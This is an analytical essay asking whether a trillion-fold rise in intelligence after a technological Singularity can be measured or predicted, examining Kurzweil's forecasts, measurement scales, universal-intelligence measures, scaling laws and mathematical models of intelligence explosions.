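# Can a trillion-fold increase in intelligence after a Singularity be predicted or reasoned about?

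## Who forecast a trillion-fold increase, and how was the number reached?

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised period in which machines more intelligent than people change the world too fast for unaided people to follow. Most writers on the subject expect it to bring superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best human minds across nearly all intellectual work. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil forecast that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence of his own day. He also asked how people with limited biological brains could imagine a civilisation "with its intelligence multiplied trillions-fold". A trillion-fold increase is twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or about forty doublings.

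### The idea before the numbers

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the classic statement of the mechanism behind the forecast. Kurzweil reprints it in *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil Library, 2005), the opening chapter of his book. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Today this loop, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems that then do the same, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

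Good gave no rate of improvement and no upper limit. His reasoning is consistent with machines ten times as capable as people or a trillion times as capable, so any specific number has to come from another source. In this passage, he also left open whether each generation of machines might find the next one harder to design.

The word "Singularity" has a separate origin. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technical progress as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word to machine intelligence in a 1983 magazine article and then in a 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA organised. He based his expectation of rapid change on a comparison with evolution. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural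 selection works, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Vinge thought that machines running such experiments much faster still would mark as large a break with the human past as the one between people and the lower animals.

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, commenting on Vinge, pointed out that people were using "the Singularity" for at least three separate claims, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. These were that technological change will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can know what the world will be like afterwards. Some of these claims could be true without the others. Bostrom expected, for instance, that machinery able to build almost anything molecule by molecule would speed up technology enormously even without superintelligence, but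 that no Singularity would follow, because people would still need years to design the complicated things they wanted built. He doubted Unpredictability even if the other two claims were true, because it means that knowing about the later world is impossible, which is a much stronger claim than that people know little about it now.

Kurzweil's forecast is primarily a claim about fast change, from which he infers superintelligence. He also asks about limited brains, which raises the difficulty of foresight, but he thinks people can say meaningful things about the period. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he writes that computation, memory and intelligence all stay finite, however vast they become, so he does not mean a mathematical singularity, where a quantity becomes infinite.

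### How Kurzweil reached a billion

Kurzweil measures both computers and brains in calculations per second (cps). He starts from an estimate that 10¹⁶ cps, or ten quadrillion, would reproduce the function of every region of one human brain. He based this on estimates for small parts of the brain, which he scaled up to the whole. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the image processing in 0.02 grams of retina. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ cps. Kurzweil got about 10¹⁴ again from software that locates sounds as well as people do, and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of ten thousand neurons of the cerebellum. He then rounded up to 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

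He also gave a higher estimate, about 10¹⁹ cps, for simulating every neuron in detail and not only what the brain's regions do. He multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by about a hundred events per second for each connection and a thousand calculations per event. The result is a thousand times his other estimate, and the difference causes some confusion later on.

He multiplied 10¹⁶ cps by ten billion brains to get 10²⁶ cps for humanity as a whole. Fewer than ten billion people were alive in 2005, so rounding up slightly favours humans in the comparison.

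The machine side of the forecast depends on price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil estimated that it doubles about every year, which multiplies it by a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out the rest of his calculation with page references. Kurzweil predicted that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ cps, and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. That adds 10²⁶ cps of new capacity a year, about equal to all living human brains. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ cps, so a year's spending will buy a billion times all human intelligence. Kurzweil dated the Singularity to the 2040s because he judged that matching human intelligence in the 2030s would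 not be a profound enough change to deserve the name.

The multiplications are right, but going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ is a billion-fold rise, or thirty doublings, and Kurzweil allows at most fifteen years for it. Price-performance would have to double every six months. If it doubled every year, it would rise only about 33,000-fold in that time, and the machines produced in 2045 would have about 33,000 times the capacity of all human brains, rather than a billion times. Kurzweil also gives a more generous figure for the early 2030s, up to 10²⁰ cps per thousand dollars, counting special-purpose chips and idle capacity borrowed over the internet. Starting from there, yearly doubling leads to about 33 million times the capacity of all human brains.

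Kurzweil knew that he needed more than steady doubling, and he argues that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, from three years early in the twentieth century to two years in the middle of it and one year by its end. In an appendix to the book, he gives a simple model of why. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, W the stock of knowledge about building computers, and N the resources that society devotes to computing. Kurzweil supposes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to N times V. If N is constant, knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. But a more useful technology attracts more money, so he lets N grow exponentially as well, and W then grows as the exponential of an exponential. The model shows how the doubling time could shrink, but it assumes the two proportionalities, and Kurzweil relies on the fit to his twentieth-century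 data to support them.

According to a formula fitted to that data in the same appendix, a thousand dollars will buy computing power equal to that of the whole human race around 2049, a few years later than the mid-2040s date in the main text. The difference is small for a forecast on this scale, but it means the famous date of 2045 is less exact than it looks.

AI Impacts also found that Kurzweil compares the capacity produced in one year with the total capacity of all existing brains. This matters little, because if output doubles yearly, everything ever made adds up to only about twice the latest year's production. The choice of threshold is a more serious problem, because the calculation doesn't explain why a disruptive change should wait for a billion-fold excess instead of arriving in the 2030s, when machines match people in total capacity. AI Impacts suggests that the billion-fold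 threshold makes more sense as a way to set an upper bound on the date. Kurzweil also held that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and expected brain research to supply the missing software in time. AI Impacts notes that he never measured progress in brain research in years or compared it with progress in hardware.

### From a billion to trillions of trillions

In the Kurzweil Library chapter, Kurzweil forecast that by the end of the century the nonbiological part of "our intelligence" would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. Yearly doubling alone comes close to this, since 55 doublings after 2045 turn a billion into about 36 trillion trillion.

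In the *Epilogue*, however, he credits the civilisation of 2099 with 10⁶⁰ cps. That is 10³⁴, or ten billion trillion trillion, times the 10²⁶ cps of all human brains. His two forecasts for the same date differ by several orders of magnitude, even if one reads "trillions of trillions" generously. Capacity would have to double about every eight months for more than half a century to reach 10⁶⁰ cps from the 2045 level.

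The *Epilogue* also gives two upper limits, which are not dated forecasts. One is 10⁴² cps for a kilogram of matter organised as a "cold" computer, one that gives off hardly any heat. Kurzweil assumed that the roughly 10²⁵ atoms in a kilogram could store 10²⁷ bits, and that each bit could change state 10¹⁵ times a second. At that rate, the 10⁶⁰ cps forecast for 2099 would need 10¹⁸ kilograms of such matter, about one six-millionth of the Earth's mass. The other limit is 10⁹⁰ cps for the entire universe.

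He compares both with all the human brains on Earth, but the printed ratios are inconsistent. He writes that the kilogram computer is 10¹⁶ times more powerful, which fits a human total of 10²⁶. He writes that the universe is "one trillion trillion trillion trillion trillion" (10⁶⁰) times more powerful, but dividing its 10⁹⁰ by 10²⁶ gives 10⁶⁴.

The book's endnotes explain the difference. Kurzweil calculated the ratio for the universe twice. He got 10⁶⁴ using 10¹⁶ cps per brain. The higher estimate of 10¹⁹ raises the human total to 10²⁹ and lowers the ratio to 10⁶¹, which he rounded down to the figure in the text, five trillions multiplied together (10⁶⁰). He returned to the lower brain estimate one sentence later, for the kilogram computer. The multiplication is correct, but the brain estimate changes between neighbouring sentences. In his third chapter he had compared the same kilogram computer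 with human brains using the higher estimate, which made it only ten trillion times more powerful than all of them combined.

### What the trillions are multiples of

All of these figures are ratios of computing power. Kurzweil writes "intelligence" in most of them, but he is comparing calculations per second, and he concedes in passing that computer capacity makes intelligence possible but is not its sole determinant. The baseline also varies. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), he again used a billion, this time to compare computers twenty-five years ahead with those of the day. On the jacket of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, the publisher compares "our intelligence" with what it is today.

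| What Kurzweil or his publisher rates | Compared with | Ratio | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand dollars of computing in 2030 | One human brain | About a thousand | Kurzweil |
| Machine intelligence created in 2045 | All human intelligence in 2005 | A billion | Kurzweil |
| Computers twenty-five years ahead | Computers at the time of the interview | A billion | Computer History Museum |
| "Our intelligence" in the Singularity | "Our intelligence" today | Trillions | Jacket, Kurzweil |
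| Nonbiological intelligence by 2100 | "Unaided human intelligence" | Trillions of trillions | Kurzweil Library |
| A one-kilogram cold computer | All human brains | 10¹⁶ | *Epilogue* |
| The universe as a computer | All human brains | 10⁶⁰ | *Epilogue* |

"Unaided human intelligence", in the forecast for 2100, could mean one person's or everyone's, and the choice can move a date by decades. On Kurzweil's figures, humanity today has ten billion times the capacity of one brain. A trillion times one brain is therefore a hundred times all brains, and on his schedule the world's yearly production of computers passes that level in the 2030s. A trillion times all brains comes after 2045, ten years later if capacity doubles every year.

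None of these calculations ends at a trillion (10¹²). The phrase "trillions-fold" seems to loosely restate a question in the *Epilogue* about how people whose brains are each limited to between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ cps can imagine a civilisation with 10⁶⁰ cps. That civilisation would have between 10⁴¹ and 10⁴⁴ times the capacity of one brain. When Kurzweil recast the question for readers without the exponents, he wrote "trillions-fold", which is smaller by about thirty orders of magnitude. The phrase is best read as "enormously", since most of the actual numbers in the forecast are either much smaller or much larger.

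### The millionfold figure of 2024

Nearly twenty years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil described the Singularity as people merging with AI and gaining "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". The publisher's cover text describes a millionfold increase in intelligence by 2045. This looks like a retreat by a factor of a thousand from his earlier figure of a billion for the same year.

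But the newer figure compares an enhanced person with that person's own brain, before extra layers of artificial neurons running on remote computers were added, while the 2005 figure compares a year's production of machines with the whole human race. The two can be related by sharing the 2045 production of 10³⁵ cps equally among ten billion people, which gives each person 10²⁵ cps, a billion times one brain. A person enhanced a millionfold would then be using a thousandth of an equal share, which is possible if most computing goes to other things. So the millionfold figure is neither a retraction nor a restatement of the older forecast.

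Kurzweil kept the date of 2045 and described the world as on schedule for it, though he had some reason to withdraw the forecast. He reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he was writing as when the 2005 book came out. That is a doubling every sixteen months over some eighteen years. Yearly doubling would have given about 260,000 times as much, and a shrinking doubling time even more.

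## What would "a trillion times more intelligent" mean?

Kurzweil's ratios are multiples of calculations per second. Such multiples make sense because a computer that performs twice as many calculations each second has twice the computing power, whatever the unit. Whether intelligence can grow by a factor of two, let alone a trillion, depends on whether anyone can measure it on a scale where ratios are meaningful.

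### Which scales allow multiples

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how freely one can change their numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Geologists rank minerals by hardness, for example, and squaring every number would leave the ranking unchanged. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. "Twice as hot" has no meaning in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has equal units and a true zero, so two metres is twice one metre, and the ratio is the same in feet. Saying that one thing is a trillion times another makes sense only on a ratio scale.

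Stevens put intelligence tests among the ordinal scales, though he added that their makers try to approximate interval scales and that their users need no definition of zero intelligence. To calculate an IQ, test makers rank a person's result against those of a sample of the population and convert the rank into a number. By convention, the average is 100 and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 15. Someone with an IQ of 150 therefore has one and a half times the average score. If test makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would score 833, or 1.67 times the average.

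An IQ score indicates how rare a person's result is. If scores follow the bell curve even at the extremes, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and a one-in-a-trillion scorer would have about 205. Multiplying the average score of 100 by a trillion gives an IQ of 100 trillion, but no population could be large enough for anyone to rank that high.

Statisticians have argued about Stevens's scheme since he proposed it. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people were using it to guide the design of statistical software without answering the classical criticisms. Stevens himself admitted that averaging ordinal data, which his rules forbid, often leads to fruitful results. But this dispute is about which statistics are useful to compute, so even if the critics are right, a ratio that changes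 whenever someone moves the zero is still arbitrary.

Stevens thought some mental quantities could have a ratio scale, and he had helped to build one for loudness by asking listeners to judge the ratio between two tones. Nobody has a comparable procedure for intelligence, and it is hard to see who would judge minds far above the human level.

### Speed, copies and quality

Some properties of minds, such as their speed and number, do have ratio scales. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, and it need not be faster than they are at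 other work.

A mind running a trillion times faster than a human mind would do about 31,700 years of thinking in one second. Bostrom's hardware comparison is more modest, with electronic components ten million times faster than neurons. A mind sped up by that factor would do nearly four months of thinking in one second, and a hundred thousand copies of it would do a trillion years of human thinking every year. This gives "trillion-fold" a definite meaning, but only as an amount of thinking, because these minds need never have a thought that a person couldn't have had, given enough time.

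The labour also does not produce results at a fixed rate. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, which a person sped up tenfold does ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side do it only a little sooner than one. *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo's reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the collective form as a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. By that definition, a large number of members is necessary but not enough.

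Science may be a large-scale case of the same thing. In the discussion under the reading guide, one participant reported that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, based on his count from four lists of significant advances. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about as much, which would leave the total number of advances flat. He had not published the count, and others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries first. The figures are too rough to rely on, but both explanations are reasons not to expect a trillion times as many researchers to make a trillion times as many discoveries.

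In *Can Intelligence Explode* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asks whether greater speed amounts to greater intelligence. He imagines a simulated society whose computers keep getting faster. If its inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, nothing changes for them, except that the outside world seems to slow down. If only the inhabitants speed up, they have longer to think about each thing they observe. Their decisions should improve, but there may be a limit to how much they can learn from the same information by thinking longer. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear sign that decisions get better as more individuals take part in them. He concludes that speed could increase explosively without causing an intelligence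 explosion.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel take the opposite view, that speed does lead to greater intelligence, because even human-level thinking would be more effective a thousand times faster. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Hutter denies only that a faster agent is any cleverer per thought. He accepts that it makes more intelligent decisions per hour of outside time, which is what matters to anyone competing with it.

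Most people who heard that a machine was a trillion times more intelligent than they are would think of quality, the one form with no unit. Hutter points out that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, without being faster. *Superintelligence 5* remarks that it isn't obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by any factor, especially as a mind can be better in several ways.

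Kurzweil's own definition of intelligence makes his use of the word harder to defend. In a book published in 2000, he defined it as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Calculations per second are one of those resources, so by that definition a machine that uses a trillion times as many calculations as a person to reach the same goals is less intelligent.

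### A trillion-fold improvement at chess

Chess is a much easier case, because games have results and players have ratings. In the Elo system, the difference between two ratings is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds that the higher-rated player wins, with a draw counting as half a win. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one. A trillion is 10^12, so a trillion-fold gain in the odds is 12 × 400, or 4,800 points. That is about forty doublings of the odds, each adding about 120 points.

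The philosopher Toby Ord uses this example in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He explains that Elo ratings are logarithms of a more fundamental quantity, a player's "strength" in the Bradley-Terry statistical model. The ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that the first beats the second. Papers that describe progress in computer chess as merely linear are measuring it in Elo. If a program gains 50 Elo points a year, its rating grows linearly, while its strength grows exponentially, by a third each year. After 96 years, its rating is 4,800 points higher and its strength is a trillion times greater. Both descriptions fit the same games, and Ord doubts that either is the best one.

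By Stevens's test, Elo is an interval scale, because adding a thousand points to everyone's rating does not change the predicted results. Strength has the true zero that a ratio scale needs, so "a trillion times stronger at chess" means that the weaker player would expect to score one point in about a trillion games. Nobody could play enough games to check this directly. One would need a chain of thirteen players, each a ten-to-one favourite over the next, and would have to assume that the odds multiply along the chain.

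Even at chess, the number depends on the scale chosen for strength. One could square every player's strength and say that the odds of winning equal the square root of the ratio of strengths. The new model would predict the same results, but the stronger player would be a trillion trillion times as strong. Few people would do this, because odds are a natural measure there, but nobody knows what the natural measure of intelligence in general would be.

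### Measures that reach infinity and measures that do not

Ord divides the difficulty into two problems. The first is that people disagree about what intelligence is, and some do not think it is a matter of capability at all. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so measuring it would require dividing what the system can do by the data and computing power it needed. The second, less familiar problem is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, they could still disagree about what numbers to attach to the ranks. The same progress may therefore speed up on one reasonable scale and slow down on another.

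Whether a process is heading for a mathematical singularity has the same answer on a wide range of scales. If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, and if one becomes infinite at a certain date, so does the other. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other. The size of a finite increase, however, depends on the scale. When a quantity grows a trillion-fold, its base-ten logarithm rises by only twelve.

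Other pairs of measures are not similar, and Ord gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. An engineer might record the average time between failures, which goes to infinity if the system becomes perfect, or the percentage of tasks it gets right, which stops at 100. If the system goes from failing once in every ten tasks to once in every ten trillion, its time between failures rises a trillion-fold, while its success rate rises from 90 percent to very nearly 100. Ord borrows a distinction from physics to explain this. The first mathematical description of a black hole had singularities at its outer boundary and at its centre. Physicists eventually traced the one at the boundary to their choice of coordinates, but no change of coordinates removed the one at the centre. An infinite time between failures is like the singularity at the boundary, because it depends on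 the choice of measure.

He applies this to a popular measure of AI progress, the research organisation METR's time horizon, which is based on how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks an AI system can complete. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of computer work in METR's test with perfect reliability and for any length of time, but it could still lack creativity, the ability to go on learning, or other skills that the test leaves out. A trillion-fold rise is hard to interpret because, starting from a horizon of one hour, it leads to tasks that would take a person about 114 million years of continuous work, and nobody can time a person on those.

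### A universal measure and its ceiling

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Hutter tried to put all minds on a single scale. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent takes actions, and its environment sends back observations and a numerical reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a dollar when it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

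An agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is a weighted sum of its results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

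The weights are a form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. They consider 10 the intelligent answer because its rule is simpler, and they want a measure that rewards agents for reasoning this way.

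No agent can score more than 1, because no reward exceeds 1 and the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. An agent that scores 0.01 can improve its score at most a hundred-fold.

A trillion-fold gain would be possible only for an agent that starts with a score below one trillionth, and it is doubtful that any agent scores that low. Suppose a 20-bit program can describe an environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Every agent, even one that acts at random, would then score at least 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, from that environment alone, so the best possible agent could be no more than about a million times as intelligent as a random one. A trillion-fold difference would be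 possible only if the shortest program for any such environment were at least about 40 bits long. People presumably do far better than random agents in simple environments, so the largest possible gain over people is smaller still, though Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score.

The length of a program depends on the computer it runs on, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching machines can add a fixed number of bits, and forty extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a trillion. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple, but they concede that there is no elegant way to choose one. A factor of a trillion on this scale could therefore come entirely from the choice of machine.

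Hutter noticed that relabelling the scale can also remove the ceiling. If an agent scores I on a scale with a maximum of 1, its new score is 1/(1 − I). The agents stay in the same order, but the new score approaches infinity as I approaches 1, and an agent a trillionth short of the maximum scores a trillion. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because the new one counts an almost imperceptible improvement near the top as an enormous leap. He leaves open the possibility that tiny differences near the top would decide who wins, as split seconds do in a race, though he calls the analogy weak. He also doubts that people are already close to the maximum, but says he can't rule it out.

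The measure is also hard to turn into a practical test, because its exact value can only be approached by ever longer computation (Legg and Veness, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011). *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, the weights given to the environments lose their justification, and changing the weights can change which agents rank as more intelligent. By Legg and Hutter's reasoning, the chess computer Deep Blue is less intelligent than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Giving chess half of the total weight would reverse that ranking.

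The most thorough formal definition so far does not support the idea that intelligence can be multiplied indefinitely, but this does not prove that intelligence has a ceiling. A different measure might have none, and Hutter allows that the scale may be unbounded in a world as rich as the real one.

### From computing power to ability

Intelligence has no agreed unit, but we can estimate how a trillion times more computing power would affect a language model. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of a text, fell in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cut the loss by about 11 percent. At that rate, a trillion-fold increase would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.6), or about a quarter.

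Cutting a model's loss to a quarter, from 2 to 0.5 in the usual units, raises the probability it typically gives to the correct next fragment of text from about 14 percent to about 61 percent, between four and five times as high. The gains multiply over a longer text, so for a page of 500 fragments, the probability that the model gives to exactly that page rises by a factor of about 10³²⁶. People who agree on what the model does can therefore describe the same improvement as four-fold or as far more than a trillion-fold.

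The conversion assumes that a line fitted to the models of 2020 continues for twelve more orders of magnitude, and that there is enough text to train on. It also assumes that the loss can keep falling, but the loss has a floor above zero because even a perfect predictor could not guess every next word. Later scaling laws include this floor explicitly. If it is higher than a quarter of today's loss, no amount of computing will bring the loss down to the predicted value.

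Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead bases the conversion on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. It estimates that software progress alone could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude in its summary, or about 12 in its main text. It equates this with about four "GPT-sized" jumps in capability, each as large as the jump from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A trillion-fold increase in effective compute would then be worth slightly fewer than four such jumps.

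This gives a better sense of what a trillion-fold increase might be like than the loss does, because people have used these models and seen how they differ. Under the 2020 law, a jump of this size lowers the loss by only about 30 percent, so modest changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. Four more jumps would be an enormous advance, though the word "trillion" hardly suggests so few.

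Forethought makes the conversion conditional on the recent relationship between effective compute and capability continuing to hold. That relationship is based on very few jumps, and the estimate extends it by four more. The estimate also treats the jumps as equal in size. They may be equal in effective compute, but an ordinal scale can't show whether ability increased as much from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as it did from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

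Both conversions also average over tasks that benefit to very different degrees from extra computing power. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that is easy to find, so a trillion times more computing power would add nothing. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take far more computing power than anyone has, and extra power still helps. Hutter adds that many learning programs stop short of the best possible performance, however much computing power they get. Ord thinks a system built with present methods might remain weak at work whose quality can't be checked automatically, even with unlimited effective compute, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers.

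### Is a rough comparison enough?

Loosemore and Goertzel concede that no measure of general intelligence is precise, objective and usable far beyond the human range, but they argue that the case for an intelligence explosion doesn't need one. They think it can simply describe machines as being as far beyond people as people are beyond mice or cockroaches, without measuring that gap. Good's original argument supports them, because each step requires only that one machine designer be better than the last, which an ordinal scale can express.

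People write, build and plan in ways that no number of mice could match, and this is clear without a formula for measuring intelligence. If machines were to people roughly as people are to mice, we could reasonably expect them to do things that people could not do at all, and to win most contests that depended on thinking.

Loosemore and Goertzel's own illustration, however, for the moment puts the whole increase into speed. They describe a world of AI scientists a thousand times more capable than people, who go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. That day equals a thousand days of human work, or a little under three years, so the example describes a brilliant physicist working very fast. A mouse thinking a thousand times faster would not discover relativity. Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledge that faster hardware is the more familiar and reliable route. Deeper thinking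 is probably harder to achieve and may have limits that nobody yet understands. The evidence is therefore stronger for machines that think like people at great speed, and speed alone does not support the comparison with mice.

The comparison with mice or cockroaches doesn't support a specific number either, because the essay treats the two animals as interchangeable even though mice are far above cockroaches. The essay stops at a thousand times the human level, on the grounds that going further would stretch present human concepts too far. Kurzweil's trillion is a billion times larger than that, and accepting all the essay's claims about mice would give no reason to prefer a trillion to a million.

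## Do models of an intelligence explosion reach a trillion-fold?

People who build mathematical models of an intelligence explosion avoid most of the problem of units by modeling the growth of something measurable, usually software efficiency. Efficiency doubles when an AI system needs half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. A trillion-fold rise in efficiency therefore has a definite meaning, even if nobody knows how much more intelligent it would make a machine. The models then calculate what happens when better AI speeds up AI research, especially whether each improvement comes sooner or later than the one before.

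### One equation, three kinds of growth

Most of the models start from the same equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is its growth rate, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r describes how strongly the current level of A contributes to its further growth. If r equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the times shrink so quickly that A becomes infinite at a definite date, which is a mathematical singularity.

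Small differences in r greatly change how long forty doublings take, because each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes two years. Forty doublings then take 80 years if r is 1, about 418 years if r is 0.9, and about 28 years if r is 1.1. A forecaster who knew only that r was between 0.9 and 1.1 would therefore be unsure whether a trillion-fold increase was decades or centuries away.

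Steady exponential growth could also produce a trillion-fold increase within decades. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a trillion-fold increase takes twelve years. But much of the growth comes from buying more computers, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that electric power, capital or the size of the economy may limit that growth. They cite an estimate that software efficiency alone triples each year, which would produce a trillion-fold increase in about twenty-five years. An intelligence explosion would matter mainly because it might deliver the increase sooner, or after the money for more computers had run out.

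### When software does the research

To decide what r might be, modellers borrow from the economics of innovation. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology that separates two kinds of diminishing returns:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ measures how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about one and a half times as much progress. The exponent β, which is above zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances.

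With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this model is slower than exponential. Steady exponential growth requires a society to keep adding researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because technology contributes to its own growth but needs a growing workforce from outside to keep up its pace.

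AI could supply that workforce. If AI systems can do the research, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run. L is then computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives A the exponent 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra researchers each improvement provides outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next one. With a λ of 0.6, for instance, progress accelerates if β is 0.5 and slows down if it is 0.7.

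Jones's assumption about duplicated effort may be too pessimistic for machines. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) thought that multiplying a machine's capacity would multiply its scientific output by a much larger factor. He reasoned that human scientists share their ideas through the narrow channel of language, while every part of a large machine could have rapid access to every other part. If he was right, λ would be above 1, and acceleration would be much easier to achieve. But he offered no measurements, and present AI systems that work together mostly exchange text.

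### Why the time for each round matters

Growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. In his 2026 paper for Forethought, Toby Ord gives the example of a quantity A that grows at a rate of A × log(A). It grows as the exponential of an exponential, like computing power in Kurzweil's appendix, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but still finite at every date. The equation with A^r excludes this case, because it allows nothing between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in a finite time.

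Ord's more important objection is that AI does not improve continuously. People or machines must design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. He therefore treats progress as a series of steps and calls the time each step takes the generation time. A finite number of finite steps cannot reach infinity, so a mathematical singularity would require infinitely many steps within a finite period.

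Intelligence can grow without limit in a finite time only if the generation time, meaning the time each pass of improvement takes, shrinks towards zero fast enough for the times to add up to a finite total. If successive passes take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many passes fit into 2 years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the times also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The improvements must also add up to an unlimited total, but even a constant small gain from each pass would satisfy this requirement.

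Ord uses two imaginary loops to show that the two conditions are independent. In the first, the nth pass takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows enormously but never becomes infinite, because the time per pass shrinks slightly too slowly. In the second, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 of a unit and adds only 1/n to A, but A becomes infinite in a finite time.

The same two loops show that a proof that growth cannot be infinite is no reason to think it will stop short of a trillion. Let A start at 1 and measure time in years. The loop that never becomes infinite raises A to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and passes a trillion on its fourth round, after little more than two years. The loop that does become infinite takes about a hundred years to reach a trillion, and almost all of its growth happens in an immeasurably short time at the end.

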